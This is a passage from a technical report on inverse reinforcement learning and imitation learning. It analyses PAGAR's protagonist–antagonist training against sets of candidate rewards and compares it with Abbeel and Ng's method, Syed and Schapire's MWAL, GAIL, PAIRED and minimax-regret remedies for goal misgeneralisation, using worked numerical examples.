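With |δ| = 0.1, the minimax-regret policy earns 0.91. With |δ| = 1, it earns 0.5, half of what the expert earns, even though the expert is optimal under r. Every policy does at least as well as the expert under the reversed reward, however small that reward is, so the count that Zhou and Li started from would have excluded it for any k smaller than the total number of policies.

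In this example r itself cannot be scaled up. If rewards of both signs can be any size, the result is different but no better, because hedging over the set reduces to plain imitation. Suppose the expert's regret under some reward r is g > 0. The set then contains r multiplied by |δ|/g, under which the expert's regret is |δ|. The minimax-regret policy's regret under this scaled reward is also at most |δ|, so its regret under r is at most g, and it does at least as well as the expert. If g is zero, r can be scaled up without limit, so the policy must have zero regret under r too. The same reasoning applies to −r, so the policy earns exactly what the expert earns under every reward. It therefore has the expert's occupancy measure, whatever the value of δ.

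A designer can avoid both outcomes by rescaling every reward so that its best and worst attainable returns differ by 1. With a threshold of δ = −0.1, a reward then enters the set only if the expert gets at least 90% of the way from the worst return to the best. The reversed reward in the example would score −1 and be excluded. Constant rewards can't be rescaled this way because their best and worst returns are equal, so the designer has to drop them.

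### How published methods fix the scale

Most published limits stop rewards from growing too large, but not from shrinking towards zero. Lazzati and colleagues keep rewards between −1 and 1, and Abbeel and Ng keep the length of the weight vector at or below 1. In the one-step problem, the surviving weights run from −U to 1, a range that includes zero.

Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, to remove the ambiguity of scale. This fixes the total reward but not the size of the differences between policies. The requirement excludes −r, but adding a large enough constant to −r and dividing by the total gives an allowed reward that represents the same preferences. A mixture of 1% of this normalized −r and 99% of a constant reward is also allowed. Every policy earns the same from the constant part, so the expert's regret under the mixture is a hundredth of its regret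 under the normalized −r.

The entropy bonus in maximum-entropy IRL does set a minimum size. Let H_max be the entropy of uniformly random behaviour. The subtracted term in J(r) is at least the random policy's return plus H_max, so any reward with J(r) ≥ δ must satisfy

U_r(E) − U_r(random) ≥ H_max + δ.

In the earlier example with two actions, H_max was about 6.9, so setting δ = −5 would admit only rewards under which the expert beats random behaviour by at least 1.9 points. If the expert beats random behaviour under a reward, any δ above −H_max excludes all reversed copies of that reward, whatever their size.

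In most of their experiments, Zhou and Li apply the threshold to a discriminator's training loss. A lower loss is better, so the condition becomes loss ≤ δ. In the maze tasks, they set δ to 1.2 with GAIL and to 0.8 with VAIL, a variant that restricts the information the discriminator can use. In the continuous-control tasks with both methods, they set δ to the best attainable loss, δ*, except for VAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In theory, a threshold of δ* leaves only the best-fitting rewards, so the runs that used it provide little evidence about the benefit of a wider set.

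Nobody has a formula for setting δ without knowledge of the task. Zhou and Li recommend starting with a small set and adjusting it according to the learned policy's results. Kim and colleagues instead start with loose bounds and tighten them while checking validation performance. Both approaches need some evidence of success besides the demonstrations, and neither can add a reward that the original family lacks.

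### Choosing one reward to represent the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways of using a feasible set of rewards in a new environment. Picking an arbitrary member is too optimistic, because it works only if that member is right. Minimax regret can be too conservative and is hard to compute. It also needs a bounded set, since otherwise worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy. They prefer to minimise average regret, which means training on the average reward, or centroid.

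The average depends on how one bounds the set. A common choice is to let each reward entry range from −1 to 1 and treat all such rewards as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal, even before any demonstrations are seen. They instead bound the optimal values of states and the advantages of actions (how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour). This gives equal weight to all the policies they consider in the environment where the expert acted, but the weights may be unequal in another environment.

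Their centroids have simple formulas, up to a change of scale and offset:

| Assumption about the expert | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Always takes an optimal action | 1 if the expert takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Maximises return plus an entropy bonus | log π(a\|s) |
| Chooses each action with probability that rises exponentially with its optimal value | log π(a\|s) minus the log-probability of the likeliest action |

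The middle formula is the reward in Cao and colleagues' family with v set to zero. Lazzati and Metelli bound v symmetrically around zero, so v averages to zero and only the logarithm remains.

Estimating these rewards takes few demonstrations. For a deterministic optimal expert who visits 50 states, each with probability at least 0.1 per demonstration, about 70 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. This assumes that each demonstration has at least as many steps as the environment has states. If the assumption about the expert is right, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward in the original environment.

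In a new environment, the centroid mostly rewards repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid on a 10-by-10 grid where the new environment reversed the direction of every movement. The resulting policy closely resembled one trained to match the expert's old occupancy measure as nearly as possible. If an expert moves right to reach a charger, the centroid still rewards the action "right" when that action moves the robot left. The feasible set also contains rewards for reaching the charger, but the average gives them no extra weight.

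## Apprenticeship learning as a game against a set of rewards

Researchers were training policies against sets of rewards nearly twenty years before PAGAR. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm limits the learner's loss under every reward in a class. In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire explicitly framed the problem as a game between a policy and a reward. GAIL uses a version of this game with a much larger set of rewards.

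### Why matching feature totals is enough

For Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums of known features, write w for the list of weights, μ(π) for a policy's expected discounted feature totals, and μ_E for the expert's totals. The return is w·μ(π), each weight times its total, added up. The learner's return therefore differs from the expert's by

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the ordinary length of a vector. If w has length at most 1 and the learner's totals are within ε of the expert's, the two returns are within ε of each other whatever the weights are.

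For example, suppose the learner's two totals differ from the expert's by 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.5. With weights 0.6 and 0.8, the difference in return is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is the largest difference that any weight vector of length 1 or less can give.

The guarantee weakens if the class doesn't contain the true reward. If the true reward differs from the nearest weighted sum by up to 0.05 per step, and γ = 0.9, each policy's return can be off by up to 0.5. The difference between the learned policy's return and the expert's can then be off by up to 1.

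Matching also limits the learner from above. A learner with the same totals as a bad driver drives equally badly.

### Syed and Schapire's game

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit. In their game, one player chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and the other chooses feature weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The policy player tries to maximise its lead over the expert, and the reward player tries to minimise it. The value of the game is

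v* = max_π min_w [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E].

The worst weighting puts all the weight on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the expert. A policy that guarantees a lead of v* over the expert therefore leads by at least v* on every feature.

The value of this game is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if the reward player moves first, and the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert under those weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* also describes Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a two-player game in which the order of play doesn't matter.

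Syed and Schapire's algorithm, called MWAL, plays the game as follows:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Train a policy that is optimal for the current weighted reward.
3. Subtract the expert's feature totals from the policy's to get its lead on each feature.
4. Multiply each weight by β^G, where G = ((1 − γ) · lead + 2)/4, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then return a mixture that picks one of the T policies with equal probability at the start of each run.

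With k features, β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)). Because β is below 1, weight shifts from features on which the policy is ahead to those on which it is behind.

Each trained policy is the best response to its weights, so its weighted lead is at least v*. The multiplicative update ensures that the policies' average lead on any one feature is at most a small error below the average of these weighted leads. The final mixture's lead on a feature is that feature's average lead, so the mixture is ahead by at least v* minus the error on every feature, and therefore under every reward in the class.

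If the features can express the true reward and each training step is exact, an error of at most ε requires no more than about

40.5 · ln k / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

rounds. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is about 2,800 rounds with two features and 18,700 with a hundred. Each round means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. The bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows faster, in proportion to k ln k.

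### Three rounds with two features

Suppose the features are speed and clearance from other cars, and the expert totals 5 on each. A policy called Fast totals 9 and 3, so its leads over the expert are +4 and −2. Another policy, called Careful, totals 3 and 7, so its leads are −2 and +2.

MWAL takes very small steps. With 2,800 rounds, a 4-point lead lowers a feature's weight by about 0.2% compared with a feature where the lead is zero. To show the weights moving within three rounds, the table uses a much larger step, which halves a weight for every 2 points of lead and doubles it for every 2 points of deficit.

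| Round | Weight on speed | Weight on clearance | Fast's weighted lead | Careful's weighted lead | Policy trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | Fast |
| 2 | 1/9 | 8/9 | −1.33 | 1.56 | Careful |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 | Careful |

The resulting mixture follows Fast a third of the time and Careful two thirds of the time. It matches the expert on speed and beats the expert by 0.67 on clearance, so it does at least as well as the expert under every weighting. Either policy alone falls 2 points short of the expert on one feature. The best mixture follows Fast two fifths of the time and beats the expert by 0.4 on both features, so the value of this game is 0.4.

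### When the learner can beat the expert

The learner can beat the expert in this example because the designer knows that speed and clearance are both good. If the designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. A policy that leads the expert by 3 points on a feature then trails by 3 points on its negative, so any difference from the expert makes the policy score worse than the expert under some reward. The value of the game falls to zero, and the learner can only match the expert's totals.

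They tested both algorithms in a driving simulator with three lanes of traffic and features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that collision rate, while MWAL's policy drove as fast as the expert with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched both rates, while MWAL's policy drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

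MWAL drove the same way without an expert, which suggests that the improvement came from the designer's knowledge of the signs. The fast expert's demonstrations seem to have done harm, since the learner that watched them still crashed every two seconds. This is probably because the set included a reward for speed alone, so the learner had to match the expert's speed. If the second expert had really wanted to hit cars, MWAL would have failed at the task with a set that excluded this preference.

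### The same game with richer reward classes

Ho and Ermon write these methods as one problem. For a set C of rewards, the learner solves

min_π max_{r∈C} [U_r(E) − U_r(π)].

If C contains all weighted sums of the features whose weight vector has length at most 1, the inner maximum is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature totals. If the weights must instead be non-negative and sum to 1, the inner maximum is the largest shortfall on any feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

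Now let C contain every function of state and action with values between −1 and 1. The reward player can give +1 to every state-action pair that the expert visits more often than the learner, and −1 to every pair that the learner visits more often. The shortfall is then the sum of the absolute differences in visits, Σ|x_E(s, a) − x_π(s, a)|. It is zero only if the two occupancy measures are identical.

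Exact matching is a poor goal when demonstrations are scarce, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the sample, and in a large environment that is most of them. GAIL therefore lets the reward player use any positive function but subtracts a penalty that depends on the demonstrations. With this penalty, the reward player's best payoff is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the equivalence and notes that it relies on exchanging the maximum and the minimum, which is possible when the reward class is unrestricted.

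Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with versions of the two older methods, giving all three the same policy network and amount of practice. The older methods mostly came close to the expert's performance on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they did worse than choosing actions at random. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated-robot tasks. Ho and Ermon explain that a linear class of rewards fails when none of its rewards accounts for the expert's behaviour. The comparison supports this, but GAIL also has a different penalty, so the size of the class may not be the only cause of the difference.

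Gokul Swamy and colleagues extend the game to other functions in their theory of moment matching, described in AIhub's *A unifying game theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021). A moment is the expected value of a function, such as a reward, over the learner's behaviour. If the average gap per step between expert and learner is at most ε under every reward in the class, the total gap over T steps is at most εT. Errors compound in behavioural cloning, so its loss can be of order εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the first bound is 0.1 and the second is of order 10.

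### How quickly demonstrations help

In Syed and Schapire's analysis, the bound on the loss of return shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a faster rate for a different measure of error, in a game with an entropy bonus and rewards that are linear in known features. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution of trajectories to the learner's, minus the smallest divergence that any reward in the class could produce. They prove that this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where earlier results gave 1/√n.

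The result doesn't require the class to contain the right reward or the expert to visit every state. They also prove that when transitions are deterministic and the class contains the right reward, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the squared error in the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

The faster rate for KL divergence gives a slower guaranteed rate for returns, because a standard inequality bounds the gap in return by a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. Even when the policy class can reproduce the expert exactly, the resulting bound is of order 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of demonstrations only halves it.

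Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that ordinary behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood, is equivalent to this game when the rewards are scaled logarithms of the policy's action probabilities. A method can therefore be a game against a set of rewards and give no more protection than copying actions, so any extra protection has to come from which rewards are in the set.

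### Maximin over rewards consistent with the expert

In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use the expert only to build the set of candidate rewards. They keep every list of reward weights between −1 and 1 under which the expert is within ε of optimal, then choose the policy with the highest minimum return over that set.

Testing whether a reward belongs to the set requires solving one reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm finds the best policy for the reward and checks whether that policy beats the expert by more than ε. If it does, the reward is outside the set, and the comparison gives a linear constraint that excludes it. Huang and colleagues prove that a method built on these tests finds the exact maximin policy in polynomial time, but the method is slow in practice.

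The faster algorithm resembles MWAL. In each round, the policy player trains on the sum of the earlier rewards plus random noise. The reward player picks the consistent reward that is worst for the sum of the earlier policies' feature totals, again plus noise. The output is an equal mixture of all the policies, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Multiplicative weights would be impractical because it would need a weight for every corner of the consistent set, and there can be exponentially many corners.

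In one experiment, the expert acted on a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner acted on a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth type added. The maximin policy avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. In a pole-balancing task with an unfamiliar block on each side, the learner stayed in a narrow range and avoided both blocks after seeing an expert who had faced only the left one. After it also saw an expert who had faced only the right block, it moved further to the right.

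The learner avoids the fifth terrain, even if crossing it would be valuable, because the demonstrations do not constrain the terrain's weight and the worst case is −1. Minimax regret can lead to a different choice. If crossing could gain or lose 1 point compared with going round, always going round has a maximum regret of 1, while crossing half the time has a maximum expected regret of 0.5. A robot trained to minimise maximum regret would therefore enter the unknown terrain on half of its runs.

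Javed and colleagues class both GAIL and Huang and colleagues' method as maximin approaches, which they consider prone to excessive caution. That criticism fits Huang and colleagues' method better, because GAIL scores the learner relative to the expert, so the learner can always avoid a shortfall by copying the expert. Javed and colleagues also object that Huang and colleagues' algorithm has to solve hundreds of full reinforcement learning problems.

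### The expert or the optimum as the standard

Huang and colleagues give an example that distinguishes these methods. An expert takes the upper of two routes, and two rewards are consistent with this choice when ε = 25.

| Route | Return under first reward | Return under second reward | Lowest return | Largest shortfall from expert | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
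| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

A learner that compares itself with the expert takes the top route, as the expert does. A maximin learner takes the bottom route, and so does a minimax-regret learner that can't randomise. A minimax-regret learner that can randomise takes the top route a third of the time, which lowers its largest expected regret to about 6.7. The bottom route earns 20 points more than the top route under one reward and 10 fewer under the other, so whether leaving the expert's route is an improvement depends on which reward is right.

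### Does standard imitation rely on a single reward?

Zhou and Li present PAGAR as an alternative to imitation learning that relies solely on the best-fitting reward. That description is fair for methods that first infer a reward and then train a new policy on it, but not for MWAL or GAIL, which train the policy against a whole class of rewards.

In their own task with states 2 and 6, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward always takes a2 and fails. Suppose instead that the learner plays Syed and Schapire's game with one feature for each state. Taking a2 more often increases visits to state 2 and reduces visits to state 6, so the learner can do at least as well as the expert on both features only by taking a2 exactly as often. If the expert's policy passes the task, so does the learner's, and the learner needs no threshold δ.

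Zhou and Li accept that PAGAR and the standard methods are both zero-sum games between a policy and a reward. They reply that the standard methods aim for an equilibrium at a single reward, and need assumptions such as sufficient demonstrations and convex sets of rewards and policies. They argue that PAGAR can reach an equilibrium with a mixture of rewards without those assumptions. They show that its objective is equivalent to training on a mixture whose weights depend on the policy, with more weight on the worst reward when the policy does badly under it.

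With linear rewards, this distinction makes little difference, because the average of two rewards in the class is also in the class. It matters more for neural networks, because one network may not be able to represent the average of two others of the same size. But the same is true of a game that compares the learner with the expert.

The choice of comparator is a more important difference. An exact copy of the expert has no shortfall under any reward, whatever the reward's scale. In the maximum-margin form of PAGAR, the copy's regret is at most −δ, so minimax regret can improve on the copy's largest regret by no more than that. If the expert also succeeds at the task, so does the copy, and PAGAR can raise the success rate only where copying fails, which can happen when demonstrations are scarce, the policy network is too limited or the environment has changed. Zhou and Li prove that a minimax-regret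 policy succeeds at the task under certain conditions. One condition is that some policy has low regret under every candidate reward, and they suggest that the expert's policy does.

Regret can be a better standard than shortfall from the expert when the environment changes. Suppose the expert earned 8 points for speed and 8 for clearance in an open building. In a crowded building, a fast policy earns 2 for speed and 2 for clearance, while a careful policy earns 0 and 8. The fast policy falls short of the expert by 6 points on each feature, and the careful policy falls short by 8 on speed and 0 on clearance. Minimising the largest shortfall therefore selects the fast policy, which gives up 6 points of clearance for 2 points of speed. This standard counts at least 6 points of lost speed against every policy, even though no policy in the new building can earn more than 2. Regret leaves out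 this unavoidable loss because it compares each policy with the best one available in the new building. The minimax-regret learner follows the fast policy a quarter of the time and the careful policy otherwise, which leaves it 1.5 points below the best available score on each feature.

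## How the protagonist, the antagonist and the reward are trained

Regret depends on the best return available under each candidate reward, which ordinary planning can't find in an environment that requires neural networks. PAGAR estimates that return by training a second policy, the antagonist, alongside the protagonist, which is the policy the designer wants. Zhou and Li took this arrangement from a method for choosing training environments.

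### PAIRED

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted to train agents in simulation without listing every situation the agents might meet. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm picks their values. Random values seldom produce anything like a maze. An adversary trained to minimise the agent's return does best by walling off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze.

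In the PAIRED method, an adversary builds a maze that both the protagonist and the antagonist play. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. An unsolvable maze gives both agents the same return, so the adversary's reward is zero. The adversary gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet, so it has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves.

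Each agent plays a maze several times. Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, which they found less noisy. This is reasonable in a maze without randomness, because one successful run shows that the goal is reachable. Where returns depend on luck, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a task gives 1 point if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does. Over five runs the antagonist's best return is almost certainly 1, so the estimated regret averages about 0.47, although no policy could do better than the protagonist.

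PAIRED aims at minimax regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that this rule chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. The proof assumes that every return counts as either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread within either class. For example, suppose successes earn 8 to 10 points and failures 0 to 1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable maze never has a regret above 2. A policy that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least 7 there, so minimax regret won't choose it. Maximin lacks this property, since one unsolvable maze that always returns 0 has the same effect on it as the zero reward.

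### Replacing environments with rewards

PAGAR keeps the environment fixed and lets the adversary choose a reward from the candidate set R_δ. Zhou and Li prove versions of the success-and-failure theorem for sets of rewards, but varying the reward instead of the environment makes the protagonist's task harder.

In PAIRED the designer trusts the reward, so any failure the adversary exposes is real. In PAGAR the adversary may choose a reward that is unrelated to the task, or even one that reverses it, unless the threshold δ excludes that reward. The PAGAR protagonist also never observes which reward is in force, so it needs a single policy for all of them, whereas a PAIRED agent in a maze observes at least part of the maze and can behave differently in each one.

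The adversary in PAGAR is easier to train than one that designs mazes, which learns by trial and error from a single score per maze. PAGAR's reward is a neural network and a return is a sum of its outputs, so the algorithm can calculate directly how each weight in the network affects the two policies' returns.

### One iteration of PAGAR

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run both policies and record their trajectories.
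2. Update the antagonist to increase its return plus entropy under the current reward, using its own trajectories.
3. Update the protagonist to increase the same objective on its own trajectories, together with a second objective calculated from the antagonist's trajectories.
4. Update the reward to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty, weighted by a number λ, that discourages J(r) from falling below δ.
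5. Raise λ if the reward breaks the threshold, and otherwise lower it.

After the last iteration, the algorithm returns the protagonist. (The general pseudocode names the antagonist as the policy to update in step 3. This is evidently a misprint, since the version for GAIL names the protagonist.)

Each PAGAR iteration takes two reinforcement learning updates where GAIL takes one, and it needs trajectories from both policies. Zhou and Li point out that the two updates can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Counting iterations alone therefore understates how much computation and sampling PAGAR needs.

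### Learning from the antagonist's trajectories

The second objective in step 3 lets the protagonist learn from actions that it did not take. It rests on a known bound on how much two policies' returns can differ:

U_r(π_P) − U_r(π_A) ≥ Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π_P(a|s) A(s, a) − C·D².

Here π_P is the protagonist, π_A is the antagonist, and ρ(s) is the antagonist's discounted visits to state s. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a over the antagonist's usual behaviour, C is a constant, and D is the largest distance, over all states, between the two policies' action probabilities.

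The 2023 paper by Zhou and Li prints the bound this way. Their 2024 paper prints ≤ and adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. Only the first form justifies maximising the right-hand side, because raising a lower bound raises the return that the protagonist is sure to get. With an upper bound, the protagonist's return may stay far below the maximised value.

In practice the algorithm replaces the penalty with clipping. Let ξ (xi) be the importance weight π_P(a|s)/π_A(a|s), the protagonist's probability for an action divided by the antagonist's. The protagonist maximises the average, over the antagonist's samples, of

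min( ξ·A(s, a), clip(ξ, 0.8, 1.2)·A(s, a) ),

where clip moves any value outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearer end. If the antagonist takes a good action half of the time, this objective pushes the protagonist's probability up to 60% and no further. If the action is bad, it pushes the probability down to 40%.

The formula comes from proximal policy optimisation, a standard training method in which ξ compares a policy with its own previous version, so it starts at 1. In PAGAR, ξ compares two separately trained networks and can start far from 1. When it does, the penalty in the bound is large, and the protagonist may seldom reach many of the antagonist's states.

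### The two reward losses

The obvious way to update the reward is to estimate both returns, subtract, and increase the difference. Zhou and Li found that this estimate can have a high variance. They minimise the sum of two other losses instead:

L_A(r) = E_A[ Σ_t γ^t (ξ − 1) r(s_t, a_t) ] + C_A · max |r|

L_P(r) = E_P[ Σ_t γ^t (1 − 1/ξ) r(s_t, a_t) ] + C_P · max |r|.

E_A averages over the antagonist's trajectories and E_P over the protagonist's. Each maximum is over the same trajectories as the average beside it. C_A is negative and C_P is positive, and both grow in magnitude as the policies become more different.

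Averaged over the actions in one state, the weighted reward in both losses comes to

Σ_a [π_P(a|s) − π_A(a|s)] r(s, a),

which is how much more the protagonist's choice of action earns in that state than the antagonist's. Minimising it raises the reward for actions that the antagonist takes more often. The advantage over direct subtraction is easiest to see when the two policies are identical. Then ξ is 1 at every step and the weighted sums are exactly zero, whereas the returns of two separate runs would still differ by chance.

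The theorem behind these losses gives only a weak guarantee at realistic settings. It assumes that the antagonist is optimal for the current reward, and its smaller error term is 2αγε/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest distance between the policies' action probabilities and ε is the largest advantage. With γ = 0.99 (the value that Zhou and Li use), α = 0.1 and ε = 1, this term is 1,980, while no return can exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

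Another problem is that the losses use the immediate reward in place of the theorem's advantages, which take later consequences into account. Zhou and Li justify this with a result from adversarial IRL that the best-fitting reward equals the advantage. But PAGAR is designed to move away from the best-fitting reward, and the reward and the advantage can then differ.

The task with states 2 and 6 shows how much this can matter. All its candidate rewards depend only on the state. In any state, each policy's action probabilities sum to 1, so the weighted reward above is zero whatever the policies do. The choice between a1 and a2 changes the return a great deal, but on average the adversary would learn nothing about it from the weighted parts of the two losses. Direct subtraction, though noisy, would handle this case correctly. Zhou and Li do not discuss it.

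### A reward update by hand

An example task has one step and two actions, a and b. The antagonist chooses action a 80% of the time, the protagonist 40% and the expert 70%. The current reward is 0.5 for a and 0 for b. The example uses the maximum-margin objective with δ = −0.3, and λ is 1.

The importance weight ξ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for b. The weighted parts of the losses are

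L_A: 0.8·(0.5 − 1)·r(a) + 0.2·(3 − 1)·r(b) = −0.4·r(a) + 0.4·r(b)

L_P: 0.4·(1 − 2)·r(a) + 0.6·(1 − 1/3)·r(b) = −0.4·r(a) + 0.4·r(b).

Both actions turn up in both sets of samples, so the two maxima are equal, and if C_A = −C_P they cancel. The best policy always takes a, so J(r) = −0.3·[r(a) − r(b)]. Adding the penalty λ(δ − J(r)) gives a total loss of

−0.8·[r(a) − r(b)] − 0.3 + 0.3·[r(a) − r(b)].

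The loss falls by 0.5 for each point added to r(a) and rises by 0.5 for each point added to r(b). A gradient step of size 0.2 therefore moves r(a) from 0.5 to 0.6 and r(b) from 0 to −0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| r(a) − r(b) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Antagonist's lead | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Protagonist's regret | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| J(r) | −0.15 | −0.21 |

The protagonist does worse under the new reward, which still meets the threshold. In the maze tasks, Zhou and Li then multiply λ by exp(δ − J(r)), in this report's notation. That lowers λ to about 0.91, so the next step widens the lead slightly faster. If the difference between r(a) and r(b) grew past 1, J(r) would drop below −0.3 and λ would start to rise.

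In this example, any λ above about 2.7 would make the update narrow the antagonist's lead instead of widening it. Zhou and Li start at λ = 1,000 to make sure the reward meets the threshold early. In their versions for GAIL and VAIL, the penalty switches off once the reward meets the threshold. But in most of the continuous-control tasks, where they set δ = δ*, they kept λ at 1,000 throughout.

### Where training departs from the theory

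The protagonist's regret after the update is 0.42, but the antagonist's lead is only 0.28, because the antagonist still chooses b a fifth of the time. An antagonist cannot beat the best attainable return, so apart from sampling error its lead is at most the regret. The lead can even be negative. A small lead at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that the regret is small. A designer could get better evidence by freezing the protagonist and training a new antagonist for much longer on each suspect reward.

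A weak antagonist also makes the threshold easier to meet. Zhou and Li estimate J(r) from the antagonist's trajectories, so the expert looks closer to optimal than it is. In the example, the estimate would be −0.1·[r(a) − r(b)], so δ = −0.3 would admit reward differences of up to 3 instead of 1.

In an appendix, Zhou and Li add two losses that compare the protagonist with the optimal policy instead of with the antagonist. They treat exp(r(s, a)) as the optimal policy's probability of taking a. This is right only if the reward is the logarithm of a probability. In the example, these probabilities would sum to exp(0.5) + exp(0), or about 2.65, instead of 1.

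Both policies train on the same reward, so they tend to become alike, which gives the adversary little signal. Suppose both learn to take action a every time. The antagonist's lead is then zero under every possible reward, even though the candidate set includes a reward that favours action b by 0.43, under which the protagonist's regret is 0.43. Taking action a 70% of the time, as the expert does, would reduce the largest regret to 0.3. The entropy bonus makes exact agreement unlikely, but near agreement still gives a weak signal. Training several antagonists from different starting points and using the best of them should help, as should giving the antagonist more updates before each change of reward, but both require more computation.

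Without an entropy bonus, the best response to any one reward in the example is to always choose a or always choose b. As the adversary changes the reward, the protagonist can therefore swing from one to the other and pass through the right mixture without settling on it. Syed and Schapire's algorithm deals with this by returning a mixture of all the policies it has trained, whereas PAGAR returns the last one. Saving protagonists from different stages of training and picking one at random for each run would recover some of the benefit of averaging with little extra work.

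Zhou and Li prove that the largest regret is convex in the protagonist's policy, so a method that searched over policies directly could not get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. But training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the problem is not convex in those weights. The theory of PAIRED has a similar gap. Dennis and colleagues show that the adversary's environments have the highest regret if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

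### Regret that no policy can remove

Even a perfect adversary can stop the protagonist from learning. Suppose rewards r1 and r2 conflict, so that the best compromise leaves a regret of 5 under each. A third reward, r3, concerns a separate choice on which a careless policy has a regret of 4. Once the protagonist reaches the compromise, the adversary keeps choosing r1 or r2 because their regret is higher. The protagonist then never trains on r3, although it could remove that regret without doing worse under r1 or r2. The minimax-regret rule rates the policies with and without this flaw equally, because both have a maximum regret of 5.

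One remedy is to hold the largest regret at 5 and then minimise the next largest. Another, which takes less compute, is to train on randomly chosen candidates some of the time. The problem doesn't arise when an agent can observe the whole maze it is in, because a single policy can then have zero regret in every maze. PAGAR's protagonist can't observe the reward, so whenever the candidates disagree, there is likely to be some regret that no policy can remove.

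### Minimax regret and goal misgeneralisation

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies environment design to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. It then navigates new mazes skilfully, but goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

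The theory compares training on average return with training on minimax regret. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a maze is called distinguishing if a mouse that heads for the corner can lose more than 0.5 there. Distinguishing mazes make up 1% of the training mazes and 90% of the later ones. A mouse that always goes to the corner can come within 0.01 of the best average return in training but lose more than 0.45 on average in the later mazes. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum loses at most 0.01 on average in the later mazes, whatever their mixture.

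That guarantee is so strong because the mouse sees the whole maze, so the minimum regret is zero. When the mouse sees only part of the maze, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no policy can avoid. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mazes.

In grid-world experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on random mazes led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods that search for high-regret mazes were more robust, even though they did not always find minimax-regret policies. These methods still produced some misgeneralisation, but the more advanced ones produced less.

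This evidence applies only partly to PAGAR, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the distinguishing mazes. They leave uncertainty about the true goal in such cases to future work, and an imitation learner has that uncertainty. The cleaning robot, for example, trained in a building that had chargers only on red tiles. With a trusted reward for charging, an adversary could design a building where the charger is not on a red tile, and the robot would learn to go to the charger. If the robot has only the demonstrations, rewards for charging and for red tiles both stay in its candidate set. In the second building, where the bare red tile is closer than the charger, the minimax-regret policy would then go to the charger on only about 42% of runs.

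## What the protagonist-antagonist experiments show

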